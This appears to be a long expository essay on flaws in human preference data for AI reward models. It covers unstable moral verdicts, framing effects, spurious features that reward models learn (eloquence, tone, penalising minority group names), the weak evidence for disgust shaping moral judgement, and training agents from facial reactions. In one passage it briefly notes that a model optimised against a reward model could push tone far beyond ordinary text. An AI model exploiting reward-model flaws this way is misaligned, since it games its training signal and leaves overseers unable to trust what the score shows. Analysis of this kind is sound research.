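These percentages reflect more instability than they seem to. A person's "usual" answer is whichever she gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from it only about 34% of the time over six occasions. An instability of 20% is more than halfway to that level. Two answers are also more likely to differ from each other than one answer is to be unusual. If a person departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15,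 or about 26%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants' answers were unstable. Their answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult, as estimated from the weights they gave to the facts in their other choices. Answers were also less stable if participants took more of the facts into account, and slightly less stable if they took longer to answer. Someone clicking at random to finish sooner would show a different pattern.

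Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how far the models for different sessions agreed about new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). Participants fell into two large groups and two small ones. The 147 people who were stable by both measures tended to rely more and more on the one fact they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable by both kept using many facts and kept changing how much each one counted. (What participants reported about their own weights didn't fully match the weights inferred from their choices.)

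A person who starts relying on fewer facts may have worked out what she thinks, or she may be tired of the kidney questions by the third session. A developer would want to follow her new choices only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over many days, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, including a Bradley-Terry model, on each participant separately. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on half of everyone's pooled choices. The individual Bradley-Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for people who were stable by both. For GPT-2 the gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. The Bradley-Terry models' predictions for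 the unstable group also got worse with time since training in three of four tests.

Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer 15% of the time at random, a model that predicts her usual answers perfectly will still be wrong 15% of the time. A developer who sees this error rate might spend a lot of money trying to improve a model that is already as accurate as it can be.

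An earlier study by many of the same researchers questioned far fewer people, but more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. They repeated some pairs they expected to be controversial and some on which they expected nearly everyone to agree. In the larger experiment, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. Across both experiments, the researchers reported a rate of around 10% to 18% for controversial pairs.

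Boerstler and colleagues could largely rule out accidental choices. Participants in the larger experiment had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Unusual answers also took longer than usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. The best predictor of instability was how closely the participant appeared to score the two patients. Results look similar for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In earlier work that Boerstler and colleagues cite, 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer to these dilemmas.

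The two kidney studies therefore found similar instability in hard cases but not in easy ones, where it was around 6% in the 2025 study and 1% or less in the 2024 study. The studies used different easy pairs and recruitment services, so it is hard to say why the results differ. In both, lay participants judged hypothetical patients over a period of days. Many participants dropped out, and those who came back for a third session were probably more conscientious than those who didn't. If so, annotators who work through a long queue for pay may be less stable than these figures suggest.

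### What instability does to a score

Suppose that an annotator has a settled preference for patient A, but that for one reason or another she reports the opposite 15% of the time. If she answers often enough, A wins 85% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry gap that fits them best is

d = ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73.

This calculation doesn't use the strength of her preference. She might think A slightly more deserving, or she might think it monstrous to choose B, and the gap would be 1.73 either way. Asking her another thousand times would only make the estimate of 1.73 more precise.

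The same error rate also shrinks smaller gaps. Let p be the share of annotators who really prefer A, and let ε be the rate at which all of them misreport. The share of recorded choices for A is then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.15, q is 0.57, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28. When agreement is unanimous (p = 1), the gap reaches its maximum of 1.73. A reward model trained on such data will separate the best replies from the worst by less than people do.

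In practice, people misreport more on hard questions than on easy ones, which makes the scores more informative than this calculation implies. With the figures from Boerstler and colleagues, a 1% error rate on an easy pair allows a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, while a 14% error rate on a hard pair allows only 1.82. The gap therefore reflects how obvious the choice was to the person making it, which is different from how much was at stake. Nearly everybody can tell that jumping a queue is worse than humming in one, so the gap between these could easily exceed the gap between two grave wrongs that people find hard to compare.

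A 60:40 split among five annotators gives a gap of 0.41 whether all five are unsure about the nurse's lie or three are convinced that she did wrong and two are convinced that she didn't.

If everyone is unsure about a case, it seems right for an assistant to say that the case is difficult. If people are sure but disagree, a good reply would explain the disagreement and perhaps not take sides.

Asking every annotator a second time usually reveals whether they are convinced or unsure. Convinced annotators all repeat their answers. An unsure annotator with a 60% chance of condemning the lie on any given day repeats her answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the chance that five such annotators all do so is 0.52⁵, or about 4%. Developers could afford this for a sample of cases, even if they couldn't double the cost of the whole dataset. The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember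 their first answer, which is why the kidney studies shuffled the presentation. A memorable story about a dying man is much harder to disguise than a table of eight facts.

### Order and wording

Some of the instability in the kidney studies may have come from the shuffling, because people's verdicts can depend on how a case is presented. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. When the researchers described the guaranteed outcome as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

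Typical effects are much smaller than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same facts. In experiments that showed each description to a different group, the groups' average answers differed by a mean of 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50). Correcting for journals' tendency to publish experiments that find an effect lowered the estimate to 0.22. By a standard conversion, the disease example comes to about 1.2.

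Findings about moral judgement also vary a good deal in how well they replicate. Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2016) describe a project in which 25 research groups tried to replicate ten unpublished effects from one laboratory. Six replicated by every criterion and two failed entirely. Another was smaller than in the original study, and the last appeared only in the United States. The results are a reason to rely on pooled estimates over any single striking experiment, although none of the ten was an order or wording effect.

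For the order in which people read cases, some of the most interesting evidence comes from professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found substantial effects of both order and wording on philosophers' verdicts, no smaller than those on other academics. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not help. Nor did it matter whether they said that they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Hiring experts or telling annotators to think harder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. (Unrelated emotions are another suspected influence on verdicts.)

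Some philosophers have concluded from framing effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how often the framing determines a person's answer. She estimates that about 80% of verdicts in the experiments she examined would have been the same under either description. On that estimate, moral intuitions are imperfect but far from useless. However, participants in most of these experiments see only one version, so the results measure only the net change. If framing moves some people in one direction and others in the opposite direction, it affects more people than the net change indicates.

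Whether a small effect matters to a reward model depends on how close the vote is. If people's views are normally distributed along a scale, and people condemn an act when their view falls past some point on it, a change in wording with d = 0.22 could reduce a 90% majority to about 86%, which is still a clear majority, but a 60% majority to 51%. With d = 0.50, the 60% would become 40%, and the reward model would learn to prefer the other reply. A developer can therefore learn very little from a narrow majority on a single wording, though the evidence hardly affects clear cases and doesn't discredit verdicts in general.

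Order effects and wording effects also need different remedies. A developer can randomise the order of cases for each annotator, which turns an order effect into noise that averages out. But annotators normally all read the same instructions, so any bias in the wording remains however many people answer. To detect it, developers would have to word the question in several ways and compare the answers.

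Developers nearly always ask which reply is better, not which is worse, and may not notice that this is a choice. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites research on choices between a holiday with great attractions and great drawbacks and one that is unremarkable in every way. People tend to pick the first holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking only for the better reply makes reward models insensitive to differences between bad replies, where safety training most needs sensitivity. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on both questions.

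### What else a reward model learns from verdicts

A verdict applies to a whole reply. If an annotator rejects a reply because it is cruel, the label doesn't show whether the cruelty, the length, the clumsy grammar or the subject led to the rejection. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other comparisons, and it will use any feature that helps to predict the labels.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how much of this happens. They distinguish target features, which developers want a reward model to learn, from "spoiler" features, which it learns by accident. They used Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,800 comparisons and two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which was trained on this dataset. A version of GPT-4 labelled every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and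 the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then estimated how much each feature added to a text's score with the others held constant.

Training on the dataset largely had the effect its designers wanted. A harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, but that could still offset almost two-fifths of the penalty for harm. Annotators who are asked whether a reply is harmful have presumably not agreed that good writing should offset harm to this extent.

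After training, the reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of all pairs. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with the human choice before training and disagreed afterwards. The labels account for some of this disagreement. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers had also often disagreed with the workers' choices. GPT-4 agreed with the human in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed both times. Either the annotators made mistakes in many of these cases, or the two language models misunderstand harm in the same way, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

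Revel and colleagues also had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred reply became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would now rank it below the other reply rose by 13%. The effect is small on ordinary text, but a model trained to maximize the score could change the tone much further, as in the earlier example of indignant replies.

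Christian and colleagues studied ten larger and more recent open reward models and found a more serious problem than a bias toward good prose. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench's ranking in January 2025. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One model ranked "love" near the top, while another from the same developer favored "freedom". The second model ranked the word "homosexuals" at the bottom, among fragments of computer code.

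To compare the models with people, the researchers used the website EloEverything, where visitors see a pair of things, people or concepts and choose which to rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. "Black people" was about 203rd in the human ranking and, on average, 6,591st in the models' rankings. The visitors aren't a representative sample and, unlike the models, they saw pictures and could ask for more context. These differences might explain a moderate gap in the rankings, but they are unlikely to explain one of more than 6,000 places.

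The models also ranked these items differently from one another. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.29 with the human ranking (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). A developer who swaps one highly rated reward model for another may therefore change what the trained assistant values without noticing. Part of the difference seems to come from the language models that developers built the reward models on. Most of the reward models also favoured common words over rare ones, which people's preferences between replies were presumably not meant to teach them.

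Another result suggests that the low scores reflect a learned caution about mentioning the groups in any context, rather than hostility towards them. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for short token sequences that one of the models scored especially low. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers both to a question about the greatest thing ever and to one about the worst thing ever. If the model had simply learned that the group was bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question.

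Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models could learn this from correct verdicts, even if no annotator is prejudiced. People write many hateful things about minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately in replies that annotators reject as harmful. The name and the low label could then occur together often enough for the reward model to penalise the name itself. An assistant trained on its scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups, even when a member of one asks for help. Researchers have found the same error in software for detecting hate speech. This explanation remains a hypothesis for these ten reward models, because their developers documented the training data too poorly for anyone to trace the low scores to particular labels.

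## Whether emotional responses carry moral information

An annotator who reads about the nurse's lie may feel angry before she reaches a verdict. Her verdict could change if the question were reworded or asked again next week, so a developer might hope to learn more from her anger.

Emotion may simply be correlated with moral judgement, in that people who condemn an act also tend to feel angry or disgusted. It may cause the judgement, so that an annotator who condemned a lie would have condemned it less harshly if she had been less angry, even with the same facts. Or it may respond to something about the lie that bears on whether it was wrong, so that emotion is correlated with whether acts are actually wrong.

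Only detection gives a developer a reason to train on emotion as evidence of moral quality. If anger merely accompanies condemnation, it is a roundabout measure of the verdict, and asking for the verdict is cheaper. If anger causes condemnation, recording it helps to explain the annotator's answer, but prejudice causes condemnation too. (Targets that consist of people's reactions, such as offensiveness, are an exception.) A developer who already has the verdict needs something stronger still, namely that

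P(W | E, V) ≠ P(W | V).

An annotator's emotion carries moral information beyond her verdict only if it changes the probability that the act was wrong for someone who already knows the verdict. The strength of the emotion might do this. An annotator calls both queue-jumping and torture "wrong", but she is presumably much angrier about torture.

Integral emotion is caused by the thing being judged, such as anger at a nurse for lying. Incidental emotion has an unrelated source, such as a late train. Only integral emotion could carry information about the lie, but most experiments on whether emotion causes moral judgement have used incidental emotion, because researchers can vary it without changing the case.

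### Intuition, conflict and appraisal

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg in treating moral judgement as mainly a product of reasoning. Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) holds instead that a quick intuition, often an emotional one, causes the judgement, and that reasoning mostly supplies a defence afterwards. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, note that Haidt uses "intuition" and "emotion" more or less interchangeably.

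If Haidt is right, an annotator's emotional response is closer to the source of her verdict than her stated reasons are, so a developer who wants to predict verdicts has some reason to record it. But Haidt's model describes how people reach moral judgments. It supports the claim that emotions cause those judgments, but doesn't establish that the judgments are good or that emotions detect morally relevant features.

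Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger role. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the theory and its two central dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless its driver diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove of pushing him. Greene and his colleagues proposed that fast emotional processes produce the refusal to push, that slower reasoning produces the willingness to sacrifice one person to save five, and that the two compete to determine the final judgment.

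Berker accepts that the brain scans by Greene's team make some version of this likely, but the evidence from response times failed. The team had expected people who approved of such killings to take longer, because they would have to override an emotion, and the averages seemed to confirm it. But the set included cases like an architect pushing his unpleasant boss off a building, which nearly everybody quickly rejects. Without such cases, the team found no reliable difference in response times.

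On this theory, an emotional signal would come mostly from one of two competing processes. A reward model trained on that signal would heavily penalize pushing the stranger and penalize diverting the trolley much less, and it would not learn what the annotator worked out by thinking.

Many philosophers treat emotions as appraisals, which can be apt or inapt. Fear presents something as dangerous, so it is apt towards a charging bull and inapt towards a harmless spider. Anger presents somebody as having committed an offence. Berker cites a long tradition, including Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, that regards emotions as an important way of discerning what matters. This is the only one of the three accounts that directly supports detection, but it requires more detailed data. A rating such as "Anger, 7 out of 10" is of little use because it leaves out what the anger is about. A developer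 can check "Anger at the nurse, for deciding what the patient could bear", which would be inapt if the patient had asked her to decide for him.

### Greene's distrust of fast reactions

On the website Edge, Greene compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient and usually work well, while the manual mode is slow but can handle new kinds of problems. He and the philosopher Peter Singer conclude that we should distrust some automatic moral reactions, including the one against pushing the stranger.

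As Berker reconstructs it, their main argument is that these reactions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", that such closeness is morally irrelevant, and that we therefore shouldn't rely on the reactions. To support the claim that closeness is irrelevant, Singer asks why it should matter whether I killed someone by a method available a million years ago or by one invented in the last two centuries.

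Berker first rejects some simpler arguments for the same conclusion. We would already need to know the right moral answers to dismiss emotional reactions as a sloppy way of finding them. Having evolved for life in small groups wouldn't be a reason to dismiss these reactions either, since evolution presumably also shaped the inclination to count lives.

Berker then attacks the main argument at several points. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path. Pushing the tray saves them but crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing is permissible, even though the harm is very close and personal. Closeness therefore doesn't fully explain which harms people reject, and whatever feature does may be morally relevant. A defender of the footbridge verdict can also reply that counting lives ignores something relevant, such as the stranger being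 a separate person and not a container of well-being. Finally, the premise about relevance comes from moral reflection, as Greene and Singer admit. He concludes that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument.

Berker seems right about this, but a developer can still learn something from the psychology. She may already believe that physical contact makes no moral difference and not know that her annotators' reactions depend on it. She could find out without brain imaging, through an experiment that varies the contact and keeps the deaths the same. Berker's point also applies to anyone who wants to trust emotion, because claiming that anger detects wrongdoing also requires a premise about which features of an act matter.

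Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, still argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. His more modest claim about new problems, that automatic reactions work best on the kinds of cases that shaped them, doesn't depend on that conclusion. If this claim is right, a developer has more reason to trust an annotator's anger at a slap than her lack of anger at a misleading pension contract.

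### The disgust experiments

Researchers who wanted to know whether emotion causes moral judgement mostly studied disgust, because people can feel disgusted by rotten meat without thinking that anyone has done wrong. If that disgust makes their moral judgements harsher, the feeling itself must be the cause. Anger is less suitable for this test because it is usually a reaction to an apparent offence, so it already contains something like a moral judgement.

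In the earliest published experiment, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants then rated the behaviour in short stories as more immoral when the stories contained their word. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) induced disgust in several other ways, and another team used a bitter drink. The table gives the effects that Landy and Goodwin calculated, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean harsher judgements.

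| Source of disgust | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotic trigger word (two experiments) | 45 and 63 | 0.53 and 0.25 |
| Foul-smelling spray | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Writing about a disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* | 133 | 0.27 |
| Gooey substance on the arms | 43 | −0.12 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The original researchers found the desk, memory and film effects only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. They suggested that the goo failed because it was so obvious a source of disgust that participants discounted the feeling. Landy and Goodwin object that this explanation could excuse any failed experiment, since nobody has said how much disgust is too much. The bitter drink was also a fairly obvious source of disgust.

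Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. The published experiments averaged 0.17, but the unpublished ones averaged only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the published experiments, the less precise ones tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small experiments that found no effect went unpublished. A standard correction, which fills in the results that appear to be missing, added ten experiments and reduced the published average to −0.01 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). Such corrections involve guesswork, but the uncorrected average of the unpublished experiments was also close to zero.

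Even the uncorrected effect size of 0.11 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. A simple experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Landy and Goodwin also regard 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the methods could provoke disapproval as well as disgust. For example, someone who has to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that could affect their answer to the next question. The best remaining evidence for an effect comes from experiments with tastes and smells, where the average effect size was 0.37, though this figure combines only eight results.

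Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, tested whether an unpleasant feeling other than disgust would have the same effect on moral judgments. Seventy-seven students rated how wrong and how negative a series of acts seemed while holding a gloved hand in ice water, lukewarm water or imitation vomit made from soup, beans and fried gluten. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, the average combined rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 4.08 with ice water, 3.62 with vomit and 3.42 with lukewarm water. The difference between ice water and lukewarm water was significant, but the difference between ice water and vomit fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

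This result can be easy to overstate, because the ice water produced more discomfort than the vomit produced disgust. In a second experiment, 61 students used bare hands, which made the two feelings more equal in strength, and judgements of wrongness no longer differed between the groups. Disgust did have a limited effect on punishment. Students with a hand in vomit recommended harsher punishment for impure acts, such as urinating on a car's door handle, than for other offences. Those with a hand in ice water did the opposite, though neither pattern differed significantly from that of the lukewarm-water group. The experiments therefore don't show that disgust makes acts seem more wrong than other unpleasant feelings do, but it may have a narrow influence on punishment. They are only weak evidence that strong discomfort makes people harsher.

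Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014) showed 51 students disgusted or neutral faces for about 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, before dilemmas like the footbridge one. After disgusted faces, the students found it slightly more acceptable to sacrifice someone (2.63 compared with 2.46 on a four-point scale), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among the 28 whose sensitivity to disgust was measured, this increase was larger in more sensitive students, while the least sensitive tended to find the sacrifice less acceptable after disgusted faces. But the students reported no more disgust after the disgusted faces than after the neutral ones, so something other than felt disgust may explain the result.

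People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral wrongs more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled 512 results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23. However, *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) presents evidence that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgements, including non-moral ones. Some people may simply react strongly to everything. If so, a developer who recorded the strength of emotions would need to compare each reaction with that annotator's usual level, or the most excitable annotators would dominate the scores.

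### What weak incidental effects leave open

Suppose an annotator's anger at the nurse she is judging is a response to something morally important. If she judges well, she will use that anger and ignore any anger left over from her train journey. Researchers who manipulated only the leftover anger would then find little or no effect on her verdict. They would find the same if she used no emotion at all, so their experiment couldn't show whether she had used her anger at the nurse. Landy and Goodwin similarly argue that reactions nobody measured, such as anger at the act itself, could still be driving people's judgements.

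The weak effects are reassuring for developers who train on verdicts, but they don't make emotion a safer signal. In the first ice-water experiment, students with a hand in vomit reported 2.4 points more disgust than those with a hand in lukewarm water, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. Their ratings of moderate offences were only about 0.2 standard deviations higher, which could easily be chance. The students apparently kept most of their disgust out of their verdicts. A sensor that measured disgust without identifying its source would have recorded their disgust at the vomit along with any disgust at the offences.

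Direct evidence about integral emotion is mixed. Olatunji and colleagues cite research by Horberg and others in which disgust at acts that people regard as impure predicted harsher condemnation of them, but anger did not. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which participants had to choose between an act of incest and allowing a serious harm. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their feelings of disgust or sympathy did. In another study, people's judgments of spitting into a napkin at a dinner party depended more on whether they believed it had affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it. In cases like these, a developer might learn more by asking people who gets hurt than by asking how they feel about the act.

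Berker mentions evidence from patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion. Many of them make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any moral standard. This suggests that people judge worse without emotion, though the damage often affects other abilities too. Even if emotion improves judgment, it doesn't follow that the strength of an emotion measures how wrong an act is.

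Almost all of this research measures how well emotion predicts or changes verdicts. To test whether emotion detects morally relevant facts, a developer could vary one fact and see whether the emotion changes. In one version of the nurse case, the patient has asked never to be lied to, and in another, he has asked the staff to spare him bad news. If annotators are angrier in the first version, their anger responds to his wishes. If they are equally angry in both but become angrier when the nurse has dirty fingernails, their anger responds to the fingernails instead. The developer still has to assume that the patient's wishes matter here and the nurse's fingernails don't.

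### Disgust at a harmless habit

Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, told 275 people about a man called John. Some read that he snacks on dead skin from his feet while watching television, and others that he snacks on chips. John then either shoplifted or masturbated in the toilet of a convenience store. Participants rated John's character as more immoral when he ate skin (4.59 compared with 3.72 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.51). But his habit made no significant difference to how wrong they judged his act or how much they wanted to punish him.

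In a second experiment, a man with disgusting habits bought dinner for a penniless stranger. Participants rated him slightly less moral than a man with merely odd habits who did the same (5.81 vs. 6.22), but they didn't rate the good deed itself differently.

Disgust seems to have affected how participants judged John as a person, but not how they judged his act. A developer who asked annotators about his conduct would therefore get answers largely unaffected by disgust. Recording their disgust instead would penalise John for eating skin, and a reward model trained on that signal might learn to prefer replies that treat him with contempt.

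Greene would presumably count disgust at eating dead skin among the automatic reactions to distrust. Haidt's model predicts that some people will condemn the habit, and may go on doing so even when they can't explain why. The appraisal account is harder for a developer to apply here, because the disgust may be apt. Disgust exists to keep things like dead skin out of people's mouths. But this is a judgement about contamination, and it would be a mistake to read it as a judgement about morality. An emotion therefore has to be both apt and of the right kind before it can count as evidence of wrongdoing.

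### Calm about distant harm

Suppose an annotator reads about a factory owner who saves money by dumping solvent in a river on another continent, making hundreds of people ill. She stays calm. Then she reads about a man who slaps a stranger in a queue, and she is furious. A reward model trained only on her emotions would give a lower score to a reply excusing the slap than to one excusing the dumping. Her verdicts would probably produce the opposite ranking, because she can recognize that the dumping is worse even though the slap makes her angrier.

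Her calm is also stronger evidence that an act was innocent when the act affects people nearby than when it affects people far away. Suppose (these figures are invented) that she gets angry at 80% of wrongs done to people nearby, 25% of equally serious wrongs done to people far away, and 20% of innocent acts. If an act affects people nearby, her calm multiplies the odds that it was wrong by 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If it affects people far away, her calm multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, so it is almost no evidence. A reward model that treated both kinds of calm alike would treat serious wrongs done to people far away as nearly harmless.

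A defender of emotion can reply that the annotator would have been angry if she had properly imagined the victims. On the appraisal account, she may be calm because she never appraised their situation, so her calm isn't a judgement that all is well. The developer could show her photographs of the victims or have her read their letters. This might well make her angry, but the signal would then depend on how moving the photographs were, and equally moving ones could make her angry at a factory that had harmed no one. Someone would have to decide how vividly to present each case, and also whether people ever owe more to those near them. The annotator's feelings can't settle either question, because what she feels depends on how those questions are answered.

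## Reward models trained on emotional reactions

Suppose a developer decides to train on annotators' anger at the nurse despite its weaknesses as evidence. She has to record each reaction, map it to a number, and attribute that number to whatever caused the reaction, because a frown specifies neither the number nor the cause. The last two steps are hardly needed with a stated verdict, since an annotator who clicks "A is better" gives both the value and what it applies to.

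### From a face to a number

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, give a simple example of the mapping. Sixteen volunteers taught a simulated drone whether to look for a hammer, a book or a bottle when they gave each of three commands. A volunteer chose a command, watched a video of the drone flying to one of the objects, and then had five seconds to show a webcam how satisfied he or she was. Software sampled about two frames a second and estimated the probability that the face showed each of seven expressions. The reward was

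r = 3·P(happy) + P(surprise) + 0·P(neutral) − 2·P(disgust) − 2·P(fear) − 3·P(anger) − 3·P(sadness),

with the probabilities averaged over the frames. A face that looked 70% happy, 20% neutral and 10% surprised would earn 2.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. For each command, the drone kept a running average of the rewards for each object and flew to the one with the highest average.

The drone learned all three commands in 57% of the 21 sessions and two of them in another 19%. The volunteers also labelled their own reactions, and many that they meant as negative had earned a positive reward. Some people's faces were much easier to read than others'. These differences mattered less than they would in a reward model that pools many annotators, because the drone only compared rewards from the same person.

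The researchers chose the weights by hand. In a moral task this choice would matter a good deal, because anger and sadness both have a weight of −3. An annotator who is angry with the nurse would lower the score as much as one who is sad for her patient.

The drone stopped after each flight, so it was clear what the volunteer was reacting to. In a continuous task, someone may smile at an event that is already over. TAMER, a method for training software agents from human feedback alone, handles this with a probability density f for the delay between an action and the person's response. An action that took place between a and b seconds before the response receives the share

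c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

of the credit. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 30% of responses come within a second, 60% after one to two seconds and 10% after two to three. A response worth +1 then adds 0.3 to the action in the last second, 0.6 to the one before it and 0.1 to the one before that. TAMER fits a model that predicts these totals, and in its simplest form the agent takes whichever action has the highest prediction. An annotator reading a long reply poses the same problem, since she may be frowning at the current sentence, the previous one or the user's story.

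### Mario, a taxi and some tin cans

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used TAMER at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the agent, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces live was too difficult. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of the family or friends training beside them.

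The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video which key a visitor had pressed. Guessing would be right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction alone, 73% with the leaderboard alone and 78% with both. The researchers then repeated the training in simulation, replacing the keypresses with the network's predictions. Agents trained on predictions for the first three groups did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. Agents trained on predictions for the fourth group reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that always received the correct sign. The simulation also made the task easier by using the faces only at moments when a visitor had pressed a key, so the network never had to detect whether there was anything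 to react to.

The visitors whose faces were easiest to read had reason to exaggerate. Emotional signals are attractive mainly because people don't control them, but a smile put on to train an agent is deliberate, which makes it close to an explicit judgment. However, the leaderboard also made faces easier to read when visitors hadn't been told to train the agent with their expressions, so real excitement seems to have helped too.

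In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to record reactions that weren't meant as feedback. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi, knowing that the researchers were recording their reactions but not why. The taxi gained 6 for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew how good or bad each event was for the person watching. They used these values to train a network to predict the event from the person's face.

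The main test was to rank the three types of object by value, which has six possible answers. The network did significantly better than chance on episodes it hadn't seen. When six of the researchers tried the same task from the videos, with the objects disguised, only one clearly beat chance. The network also transferred to videos of people watching a robot sort rubbish, where the robot earned a reward for recycling cans. Averaging the network's scores over 14 viewers produced a ranking of eight robot recordings that correlated at 0.70 with the true one. In a preliminary live test, the taxi did better than a random policy with nine of ten new viewers.

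Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people often react before an event because they can see it coming. Both problems would probably be worse with a moral story, where the reader may smile at the nurse's kindness and wince at her lie while reading a single sentence.

None of these tasks was moral. People who watched the taxi wanted it to earn money, and their disappointment at a crash didn't mean they thought it had done wrong. The method would also be difficult to transfer, because the researchers could learn what a face meant only by checking it against something like a keypress or a known payoff. To learn which faces indicate wrongdoing, a developer would need cases whose moral value she already knew, which she would have to get from stated verdicts or her own judgement, so the faces could not replace either.

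### People who don't react

Reaction buttons avoid most of the trouble with reading faces, but users press them only when they feel like it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe feedback of this kind as

Y = Y* × T,

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. Developers observe only Y. A click requires both, so silence may come from a dissatisfied user or from a contented one who didn't bother.

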